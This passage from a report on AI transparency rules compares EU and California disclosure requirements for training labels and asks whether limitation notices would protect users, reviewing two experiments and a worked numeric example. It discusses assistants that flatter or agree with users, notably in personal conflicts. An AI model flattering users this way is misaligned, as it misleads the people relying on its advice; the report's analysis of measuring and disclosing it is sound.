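| EU public summary | Commissioned labels, as an example of other sources | Nothing specific | Anyone |
| EU documentation form | Methods and resources for annotation | Measures against identifiable biases | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
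| California's AB 2013 | Types of labels | Nothing specific | Anyone |

Regulators could close much of this gap without exposing trade secrets. They could ask providers to state on the public form whether people or models made the preference judgements, roughly how many people took part, and whether the provider tested those judgements for bias towards length, formatting or agreement.

### Would a notice change what users do?

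Better disclosure helps researchers and regulators even if ordinary users never read it. Whether it also protects users depends on how they respond to a warning such as "This assistant tends to agree with you". Two experiments described earlier give indirect and mixed evidence. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment usually looked up the answer when the response they saw opened with a hedge, but telling participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment that their advice came from an AI system made no significant difference.

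A hedge is attached to one answer and gives the user a reason to check that answer. A label saying that text is machine-generated doesn't tell the user what might be wrong with it. A general limitation notice falls in between, because it describes the fault but doesn't identify the answers that have it. Neither experiment tested such a notice. Users may stop noticing a warning that appears in every conversation.

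A proper test would randomly show the notice to half of the participants, give everyone the same mixture of good and bad answers, and measure trust in both kinds. In an invented example, 80% of an assistant's answers are right. Without a notice, people accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With the notice, they accept 75% and 45%, so they have become more suspicious but no better at telling flattery from sound advice. They accept fewer errors but also reject more good answers, and the share of answers they judge correctly drops from 80% to 71%.

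A more specific notice might work better. If a developer knows that its assistant flatters people mainly when they describe a personal conflict, it could show the warning only in those conversations and suggest that users ask for the other person's side. The developer would first have to measure when the flattery occurs, which none of the three disclosure requirements obliges it to do.
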